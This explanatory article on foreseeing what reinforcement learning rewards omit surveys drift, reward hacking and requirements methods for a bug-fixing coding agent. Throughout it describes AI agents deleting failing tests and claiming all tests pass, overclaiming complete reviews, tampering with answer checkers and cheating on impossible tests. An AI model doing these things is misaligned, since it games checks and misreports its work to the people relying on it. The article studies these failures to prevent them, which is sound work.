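# Anticipating unrewarded behavioral dimensions before a reinforcement learning run begins

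## What a reward leaves out, and what can be known before training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned from text, mostly to improve its mathematics, programming and use of software tools. The grade never covers everything people want from the model, and training can change behaviors that the grade leaves out. Anticipating unrewarded behavior means looking for those behaviors before a training run starts.

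In a common coding task, a user asks an agent (a model that can open files, run commands and make edits on its own) to fix a date-parsing bug in a shared project and to stay within the parser. The reward is 1 if the tests pass afterwards and 0 if they fail. The user also wants readable code, no changes to unrelated files and an honest report of the work, but the reward doesn't measure any of these.

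### How a training run works

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it acts as a rule that turns situations into actions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In the example, it consists of every file the agent opens, every edit, and the closing report. The grader, which many papers call the "verifier", assigns a reward to each rollout. It may be a set of tests, a piece of code or another model. The environment consists of the task, the grader, and the tools and files that the policy can use.

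DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that popularized this recipe for reasoning models, gives concrete figures. At each step the developers drew 32 questions and sampled 16 rollouts for each. Fixed rules scored the answers; for programming questions, that meant running the code against test cases. The update then compared each rollout with the others on the same question, a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization:

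Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and its advantage, Aᵢ, sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that rollout's probability. If 4 of the 16 rollouts pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the series, took 10,400 such steps.

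Of the four rollouts that passed, one changes three lines and reports the change accurately. Another resembles an illustrative session in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). The agent fixes the bug but also reformats the whole file, deletes two failing tests elsewhere in the project, changes a setting that affects the whole team, and then reports that all tests pass without mentioning the deletions. Both receive an advantage of +1.73. If all 16 had passed, every advantage would have been zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that such a group provides no learning signal from the reward, even when its rollouts differ widely in debugging quality.

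The proxy reward is the reward that the program computes as a stand-in for everything its designers care about. An unrewarded dimension is an aspect of behavior that people care about but the proxy reward does not score. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every grader leaves such gaps, because people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. Tests are also limited because they examine only the finished repository, not how the agent produced it.

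### What passing the tests leaves open

Code that passes its tests is often not good enough to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real Python coding problems. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had already merged, and the estimate adjusts for this inconsistency. Their reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, breakage in other code and failure to solve the problem. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result describes models from 2024 and 2025.

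*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that agent-written code is harder to maintain, and that the difficulty compounds as people and agents reuse it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), however, ran each maintenance task twice, once from the developers' version of the project and once from the agent's, and traced the added difficulty to test failures the agent had left behind. If that explanation is right, some of what looks like unreadable code is a problem that tests can detect, provided that someone keeps running the old ones.

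Unnecessary edits are harder to count than they seem. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 7,660 successful agent runs, reverted each block of each patch in turn and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. But tests made up 61% of the extra edits, and those tests caught 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted. A designer who penalized patch length to reduce the extra edits would mostly have penalized tests.

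The unneeded code was a smaller but real problem. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks could be removed without failing a test, and 89% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed changed how the program behaved. Agents left slightly less unneeded code than developers when judged by tests alone, but more when the researchers added behavioral checks. Across models, the share of needed code had almost no relation to the share of tasks solved (a rank correlation of −0.10). On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to have a lower share of needed code (−0.59). A rising score therefore doesn't guarantee that edits are staying within bounds.

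The figures are worse for honest reporting. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within their context windows. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

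All of these studies examined finished models, whose habits may come from any stage of training. To determine how reinforcement learning itself affects an unrewarded dimension, researchers would need to compare behavior before and after it and explain any change.

### Drift, sacrifice and accidental reward

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result that helps here. If training maximizes a reward r while a penalty of strength β holds the policy near its starting point π₀, the best attainable policy is

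π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where x is the task and y a rollout. Let d measure any feature of a rollout, such as the number of unrelated files it changes. It follows that, while the policy is still close to π₀, the average of d shifts by about Cov(r, d) / β, the covariance of reward and feature across the starting policy's rollouts divided by the strength of the penalty. A feature that tends to accompany reward grows, and one that tends to accompany failure shrinks, whether or not anyone meant to score it.

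Drift is a change in behavior where this covariance is close to zero. The formula predicts no change in that case, but real training uses finite samples and shared weights, so an update that improves test results also changes other behaviors, and the reward doesn't correct those changes. In the coding example, naming conventions could drift this way. The penalty meant to keep the policy close to a reference model can also be weak. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, its coefficient was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so after the first replacement the penalty no longer measured distance from the starting model.

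Training sacrifices a valued quality when that quality competes with the score. If sweeping rewrites pass the tests more often than narrow fixes, training will favor sweeping rewrites. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) documents a case most users would accept, in which the agent became less economical but solved more tasks. A model judge compared 30 pairs of rollouts from before and after training. It tagged the later rollout as having more tool calls in 73% of pairs, greater length in 53% and more tool errors in 50%. Of 100 held-out tasks, 18 went from failing to passing and one went from passing to failing.

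Accidental reward occurs when training reinforces a feature that correlates with the score but does not contribute to it. For example, rollouts that pass the tests often end by stating that all tests pass. Reinforcing those rollouts also reinforces the statement, and the model may then make that claim when it is false. Accidental reward can also reinforce desirable features, such as readability when readable code happens to pass more often.

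One can tell these cases apart by adding a reward for the neglected quality and watching the original score. The score should fall if the quality was sacrificed for it, but should change little if the quality had merely drifted or an unwanted feature had been earning reward by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* reports such a test, after DeepSeek-R1-Zero had begun to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency declined steadily under the ordinary reward and held steady once the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly, which looks like drift in mathematics with a little sacrifice in coding. Drift can also favor a particular language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reasoning slid back towards the language that had dominated the model's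 original training text.

### Silent rewards and faulty graders

A reward can leave out something that matters, or it can encourage the wrong behavior. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on the risks of deploying reinforcement learning, illustrates both problems with a delivery robot. If the reward depends only on speed, the robot may spill coffee on the carpet, a side effect that doesn't change its reward. If the reward depends on having no undelivered mail, the robot may put the mail in the garbage. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

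The same act can be either a grader error or a behavior the reward leaves out, depending on how the environment works. Suppose the agent in the coding example deletes two failing tests. If the grader runs whatever tests remain in the project, the deletion earns the reward and the grader is faulty. SWE-bench restores the original test files before grading, as Goel and colleagues point out, so there the deletion is neither rewarded nor penalized. The distinction also depends on the goal the designers wrote down. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, defines a false positive as a reward for a response that fails the intended goal, and notes that choosing the goal is itself a decision. If the goal includes sound reasoning, rewarding a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

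Before a run, an attacker can search for faults in a grader by looking for rewards given without a completed task. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, an automated attacker that could revise its attempts found known-incorrect patches that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This search doesn't work when the reward omits a dimension of behavior, because careful and careless rollouts score the same. Finding the omission requires either a person who already knows what matters or a comparison of behavior that reveals something nobody had thought to list.

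The best-known early example involved both faults. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make learning easier, which had changed the best strategy. The points rewarded the wrong behavior and did not account for fire or collisions. The targets had reappeared from the start, so the loophole could have been found before training began.

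### Evidence available before a run

Four bodies of evidence exist before the first update, and the main methods of search draw on them differently.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification: task descriptions, reward code, statements of what users want | Wishes with no matching term in the reward | Requirements elicitation |
| Environment: files, tools, permissions, grader | What the policy could damage or exploit | Side-effect penalties, red-teaming |
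| Starting policy: rollouts sampled before any update | Existing habits and how they correlate with reward | Red-teaming, forecasting |
| Earlier or smaller runs: logs and saved copies of the policy | What moved under similar training | Checkpoint comparison, forecasting |

Requirements elicitation, a practice borrowed from software engineering, means finding out what people want before building anything. A side-effect penalty subtracts reward when the policy changes the world more than the task requires. Red-teaming here means trying to earn the reward without doing the task. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and comparing two checkpoints shows what changed between them.

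When training uses human preferences, the preference data should be treated as part of the specification. Bhalla and colleagues search this data before training for concepts that separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. In a controlled test, they planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts, which was enough to instill each trait in the model.

Rollouts from the starting policy predict later behavior less well than the covariance argument suggests. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 small coding runs and looked for the hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are reward hacks. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach it. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of tasks, the learning rate or the number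 of rollouts per task. A covariance measured at the start describes the first updates, but those updates change the policy, and the covariance changes with it. It also can't account for behavior too rare to appear in the sample. Both limits are reasons to use evidence from earlier runs as well.

### Why early discovery is worth the cost

The most obvious reason to anticipate unrewarded behavior before training is that repeating a run is expensive. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, and DeepSeek-AI put the cost at $202,000. The developers had tried their methods on a 30-billion-parameter model before moving to one with 660 billion. A missing requirement costs far less to fix if it shows up in the smaller model.

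Reward hacks can be hard to fix during a run. Deng and colleagues describe the usual loop of finding a hack, closing the gap with a reward patch (a change to the reward, grader or environment) and watching for the next one, and note that loopholes can appear faster than developers can fix them. Adding a hack detector to the reward risks training the policy to hide its hacks. Late discovery can also carry a fault into the next model. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it learned that a reward for a playful personality had been favoring metaphors about goblins.

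Searching early also has drawbacks, because each new term in the reward is another proxy that can be wrong, as a penalty on patch length would have been. Some terms also reduce performance, as the language reward did in coding. But before the run, a designer can drop a bad term after a small trial, whereas once the large run is under way, the policy has already started to adapt to it.

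## Why training pushes unrewarded behavior to extremes

An agent that fixes bugs can take only a limited number of steps per attempt, so any steps it uses to check that an edit left other files alone are unavailable for working on the failing tests. If the reward depends only on passing tests, updates tend to shift effort from the checking to the tests, and nothing in the reward keeps the checking from disappearing entirely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind.

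### The omitted-attribute theorem

Their model has a person, who cares about L attributes of the world, and an optimizer, which changes the world on the person's behalf. A state s lists the level of every attribute. The assumptions are:

- True utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also strictly increasing in every attribute. More of anything therefore uses up more of a shared allowance.
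- Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, below which it can't fall.
- The proxy is a continuous, strictly increasing function of J attributes, with J < L, and ignores the rest.
- The optimizer moves through feasible states and pushes the proxy toward the highest value that any feasible state allows, or upward without limit if there is no highest value.

The first theorem states that if the optimizer settles on a single state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the allowance, which the optimizer could use to raise a scored attribute. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the optimizer would not have settled on the original one.

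A state with some attributes at their floors may still be tolerable. The second theorem identifies when it is not. Optimization is "u-costly" if pushing the proxy to its limit brings true utility down to u or lower. (If the proxy only returns to its limit again and again, true utility need only keep returning to u or lower.) The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. For every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.
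2. For every u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

Compact here means closed and bounded: no attribute can run off to infinity in either direction while the state stays both feasible and acceptable.

The first condition implies the second. For any level u, we can call the feasible states with utility of at least u acceptable. Because this set is compact, one acceptable state has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute's floor is low enough to leave room, the same swap from that state produces a feasible state with a higher score. The new state can't be acceptable, so an optimizer that approaches the maximum score must leave the acceptable set, whatever search method it uses. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set is not compact for some u, an optimizer can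 push some proxy to its limit while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of allowance spent on it. The condition holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each additional unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of the allowance, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows.

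### A budget of 12

Suppose a policy divides a budget of 12 among x, y and z, which might stand for passing tests, readable code and care with unrelated files. True utility is √x + √y + √z, and none of the three can be negative.

| What the reward scores | x | y | z | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| x and y | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |
| x only | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |

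Adding y to the reward recovers more than half of the loss, but z stays at zero. In the second row, moving only 0.1 of the budget from x to z would raise true utility by about 0.30, but it would lower the proxy, so training moves away from that allocation.

True utility may rise before it falls. Suppose the policy starts with 0 in x and 6 in each of y and z, for a true utility of 4.90. As a reward for x alone draws equally on y and z, true utility climbs to 6, at the even split, and then falls. It drops below its starting level only when x passes about 10.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two of these the proxy includes.

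With square roots and a floor of zero, utility can't fall below 3.46 once the policy has spent the whole budget. With logarithms, utility has no lower limit as the floor approaches zero. An even split then gives 3 × ln 4, or about 4.2, while rewarding only x gives about −6.7 if the floor for y and z is 0.01, and about −15.9 if it is 0.0001. The second theorem describes this case. A designer therefore needs to know which attributes the reward omits and how bad the outcome is when they reach their floor. For example, an agent that takes no care with a production database can do damage that no number of passing tests makes up for, while an unreadable patch is only a nuisance.

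A trained language model rarely starts out indifferent to everything outside its reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this by giving an unscored attribute the weight (1 − λ)w, where w is its true importance and λ is how strongly the grader drives the policy's behavior. A scored attribute with reward weight r gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w. If the reward scores x and y correctly and λ is 0.5, the policy in the budget example puts 1.33 into z, and true utility is 5.77. If λ is 0.9, z gets 0.06 and true utility is 5.13. Their version predicts too little effort on unscored attributes, but not necessarily none. It also suggests that a rough reward for a neglected quality can recover much of the loss, since giving z a weight of one half in the reward has the same effect as λ = 0.5.

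Wang and Huang also argue that tools make omissions more common. If every tool adds one quality to check and every pair of tools adds another, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 20 create 210. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of them. But this count treats every pair as equally important and assumes each quality needs its own check, whereas a single test of the finished work can cover many.

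### When the result fails

The swap in the proof gains nothing if the attributes share no resource. If x, y and z each have a separate budget of 4, rewarding x pushes x to 4, but cutting y or z doesn't help. Those two may still drift. Wang and Huang treat finite computation as a limit that every model faces, but it matters only when the policy reaches it. An agent that finishes with half of its allowed steps unused could have checked the other files without giving up any tests.

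The result also fails when attributes can't be separated. If every unit of x comes with a unit of y, and both draw on the budget, rewarding x alone leads to 6 of each, just as rewarding both would. But a correlation in the starting policy's rollouts doesn't show that two attributes are inseparable, because the policy may still learn to trade one for the other.

The third exception is weak optimization, because a run that ends early may do so while true utility is still rising. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that training against a learned reward model raises true reward at first, then lowers it while the proxy keeps climbing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same trade-off in legal reasoning. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits the damage, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially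 as developers relax that penalty. Whether reward patching can ever finish depends partly on what limited optimization can guarantee and whether any useful proxy is unhackable.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors in a proxy reward by their effect on true reward during training and finds that some help.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. In the first, the optimizer holds every omitted attribute at its current level, so a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. In the second, the person keeps revising the proxy so that it scores the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. This works if the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between revisions. Both remedies assume a lot of knowledge. The first requires the optimizer to protect attributes that nobody has listed, and the second requires the person to know how much each attribute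 currently matters.

### Capability and sudden change in four simulations

More capable agents come closer to the limit the theorem describes, so one way to test the theorem is to keep a flawed reward fixed and vary the agent's capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before reinforcement learning became a standard way to train reasoning in language models. They built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

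| Environment | The agent's job | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Drive some of the cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic response | Set social distancing rules | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Fly a plane and shoot enemies | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | Give insulin to a simulated patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The proxies had three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy scores the right qualities but weights them wrongly, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. A proxy with an ontological error uses different quantities to capture the same goal, such as average speed in place of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or period. The pandemic proxy that did harm left out the political cost of restrictions entirely.

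The clearest case involves cars merging onto a highway, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway kept their speed. This raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer, because the stopped car never arrived. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, a capability threshold at which an agent's behavior changes in kind and true reward drops sharply.

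Making an agent more capable in ways other than increasing its size could also lower true reward. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the pandemic simulation, more infection testing lowered true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that penalized jerky movement too little raised true reward at first and then reduced it.

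Another Riverraid proxy illustrates the exception for attributes that rise together. It rewarded the plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so both rewards rose. (Some agents did exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start.)

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 rollouts. It was positive in most cases, including some where hacking occurred. The correlation was higher at a checkpoint from the first 1% of training than at the checkpoint with the best proxy score. A covariance measured at the start would not have shown that decline.

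The researchers chose the flaws in the nine proxies, so we can't use the five harmful ones to estimate how often real rewards go wrong. Some of the "true" rewards are also debatable. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced medical risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who cares most about cost.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that reinforcement learning can make proxy and true reward diverge in language models, but it gives less support to the idea that larger models always do worse.

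*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the 2022 experiments. The researchers turned a set of small grid games into text and trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on an observed reward, while tracking a hidden reward for safe behavior. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards, without the gap that appeared later. In one game, a short path is penalized only when a supervisor is present. After training, hidden reward stayed near zero in the smaller models while observed reward rose well above it. In two of three runs at 7 billion parameters, observed reward reached about 25 and hidden reward about 10. At 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. The larger model was safer in absolute terms, but the gap was about the same. In a boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over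 one rewarded tile, earning about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing in hidden reward. The researchers stopped the largest model's runs on both games before full convergence.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger models hacked the reward less. They trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that scored only the form of the output and strongly favored refusal. A separate, larger model judged the results. The share it classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% in the smallest model to 18.3% in the largest, but it still rated 54.9% of the largest model's outputs as worse than those from before reinforcement learning. When the reward also compared answers with a reference, the largest model's figures fell to 11.9% and 26.4%. In this setting,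 adding the reference comparison helped at every size, and scale alone did not make the form-only reward safe.

Greater capability seems to make exploits easier to find, but it also makes the intended task easier, which reduces the need for them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of individual features, then used hidden tests to check whether the features worked together. Nearly all models did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. The gap also grew with program size, rising by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase among the worst tenth of runs. Some of that gap may reflect weak models failing to build the whole system rather than exploiting the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which identifies exploits directly, also finds that most models hack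 more as tasks get harder. A model's ability relative to its task may therefore predict hacking better than model size does.

Comparisons of finished models suggest that training is a separate cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flawed tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.4–0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 12–16% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but these models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

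Developers can also reduce unwanted behavior. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models are all from 2025, and the result doesn't show which part of their training caused the difference.

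### Why a weak policy can look safe

A policy that wastes resources can improve without giving anything up. Suppose a weak policy wastes half of its budget of 12 and puts 2 into each of x, y and z. Under a reward for x alone, it can raise x from 2 to 8 by wasting less. True utility rises from 4.24 to 5.66, and z stays at 2, so anyone monitoring z would see a stable quality. Once the policy uses the whole budget, x can grow only by taking from y and z, and true utility falls to 3.46 when x takes all 12.

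A weak policy may also be unable to carry out a harmful strategy. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that, before reinforcement learning, some models made too little progress on complicated tasks to exploit them. The small traffic networks in the 2022 study likewise never stopped their car on the ramp. In both cases, the models lacked the skill to misbehave, and further training is meant to make them more skilled.

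Reward errors can be concentrated in outputs that weak policies rarely produce. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that excessive optimization does damage mainly through reward errors on the highest-scoring responses. A grader that ranks poor and middling work correctly may look reliable early in training, when most of the work it grades is of that quality. Its mistakes about the highest-scoring work start to matter once the policy produces a lot of it.

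Habits that are rare at the start can also spread quickly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on by tampering with the files that checked the answer. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Cheating rates were still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but several models learned to exploit the checker within 100 steps, and one ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters never learned to cheat, and the smaller models resisted more than most of the larger ones. The low starting rate didn't distinguish the models that would cheat from those that wouldn't, just as it didn't determine when hacking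 began in Deng and colleagues' runs.

Small-scale tests of a remedy may mislead in the same way. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), methods that train models to behave consistently suppressed reward hacking in 58% of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion, they suppressed it in none, and hacking rose by an average of 23 percentage points. There were few tests at the larger size, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a fix will carry over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, argues more broadly that sudden shifts limit how much assurance intermediate checkpoints and trends in smaller models can provide. It adds that the mechanisms behind a sudden change may develop gradually, so there may be earlier signs inside the model.

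Early decline can be misleading too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards under which a model can bluff. It earns b for declaring a program correct, which the grader doesn't check, and r for reporting a bug with an example that the grader confirms. If a fraction p of the model's examples are valid, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when pr/b is above 1. Their fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

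p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on the problems where the model still gives both answers, and κ is the pull from programs that really are correct, on which "correct" is the right answer. Both change during training. The pull κ starts large and then shrinks, so a run just above the threshold can first move toward bluffing and later recover. Meanwhile p̃ rises if the model gets better at finding valid examples.

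A test of this on logic problems with the same structure used two reward schemes with the same expected reward at the start. One rewarded valid answers. The other gave rewards at random, at the model's initial success rate, so improvement earned nothing extra. At pr/b = 0.95, slightly below the threshold, honesty initially fell under both schemes. It recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs that rewarded valid answers, while all four runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. The starting policy and its average reward were the same in both groups, so neither could have predicted the outcome. The outcome depended on whether the scheme would reward skill that the model did not yet have.

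## Eliciting requirements and treating the written reward as incomplete

A weak policy can look safe and a short trial can mislead, so it helps to start looking for unrewarded dimensions in the written goals, before any policy exists. Most designers don't work this way. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reward design as a manual process of trial and error, where each revision requires training another agent to convergence. Designers can find some omissions before training by using methods from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve.

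### What people can say in advance

Requirements engineers usually begin by interviewing stakeholders, the people who will use, maintain or depend on the system. For the coding agent that fixes a date-parsing bug, these include the user, the project's maintainers and whoever runs its servers. People tend to answer questions about past trouble more specifically than questions about ideals. A maintainer asked what makes a good patch may just say "clean code", but one asked about the last patch they had to undo may describe a changed setting that broke everyone's builds.

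Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, give the condition that a complete set of answers should support:

D, S ⊨ R

D, S ⊨ R means that R holds whenever D and S do, where D is the assumptions about the world, S is what the system does and R is what stakeholders require. People can leave a requirement out of R, such as that the agent's report must be accurate. They can also leave out of D an assumption that everyone makes, such as that the tests cover all the date formats users care about.

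### Goals and obstacles

KAOS is a method for organizing requirements as a tree of goals. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Letier extend it with a systematic search for ways each goal could fail.

An analyst splits a broad goal into subgoals until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each. Some goals need all of their subgoals, while others can be met in more than one way. A subgoal assigned to the new software is a requirement, while one assigned to something in its environment is an assumption, because the designers generally can't enforce it.

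First drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. One of the paper's examples is an ambulance service that must mobilize, within 3 minutes of a call, an ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes. This goal fails if the caller gives a confused location or the dispatcher picks a vehicle that is too far away. Conditions like these are obstacles. Formally, O is an obstacle to a goal G if

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

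where Dom is the set of known facts about the domain and O is consistent with them. To find obstacles, the analyst negates the goal and works backward to conditions that would make the negation true. A list of obstacles is complete if ruling out every one of them guarantees the goal:

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

This kind of completeness covers only the goals and facts that somebody has supplied. If no goal mentions honest reporting, a complete list of obstacles can still omit dishonest reporting.

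The analyst then resolves each obstacle by weakening the goal, adding a new goal that prevents or limits the harm, or giving responsibility to someone else. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend doing this early, because later stages of development treat the boundary between the software and its environment as fixed. In reinforcement learning, that boundary includes which files the policy can write to and what the grader can access.

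### The method applied to a coding agent

For the date-parsing task, the analysis could go as follows.

1. State the overall goal. The user wants the reported dates to parse correctly, the rest of the project to work as before, and an accurate account of what changed.
2. Split the goal and assign responsibility. The policy is responsible for the fix, the extent of its edits and the report. The user is responsible for describing the bug correctly, which is an assumption.
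3. List facts about the environment. The agent can write to every file, the tests cover only some date formats, two unrelated tests already fail, and nothing scores the report.
4. Negate each goal and look for causes that these facts allow. The report could be inaccurate, for example, because the agent can delete the two failing tests and then say that all tests pass.
5. Choose a resolution for each obstacle. Making the existing tests read-only would prevent their deletion without any change to the reward.

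The fourth step also shows which goals are too strict. "Edit only the parser" fails when the bug comes from a shared helper function, or when a good fix includes a new test. The analyst could weaken it to "edit other files only to make or test the fix". Unlike a penalty on patch length, the weaker goal allows useful tests.

Each candidate reward term needs the same scrutiny. For example, a penalty for omitting changes from the report might produce reports so long that nobody reads them.

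| Goal | Obstacle | Candidate reward term |
|---|---|---|
| The reported dates parse correctly | The patch handles only the formats in the visible tests | Share of hidden tests passed, using other formats |
| Other features keep working | The patch breaks a feature outside the parser | Penalty for each test that passed before and now fails |
| Edits elsewhere serve the fix | The agent reformats unrelated files | Penalty for outside edits that neither the fix nor its tests need |
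| The report is accurate | The agent deletes tests without saying so | Penalty for each deletion missing from the report |

### Looking for unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from losses that people want to prevent. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, describe its five steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundaries of the system.
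2. Draw the control structure, including what each controller can do and what feedback it receives.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in some context and a worst-case environment.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur.
5. Derive requirements that prevent it.

Senczyszyn and colleagues describe four forms that unsafe actions often take in reinforcement learning: an action may be the wrong size, come at the wrong time, be missing when needed, or be suitable in general but wrong in context. The analyst can use these as a checklist. In the coding example, the agent may skip the tests, run too few of them, or run them before its last edit. In the last case, it may sincerely report a pass for code that has since changed. The goal tree included an accurate report, but the analyst might not have thought of this timing error without the checklist.

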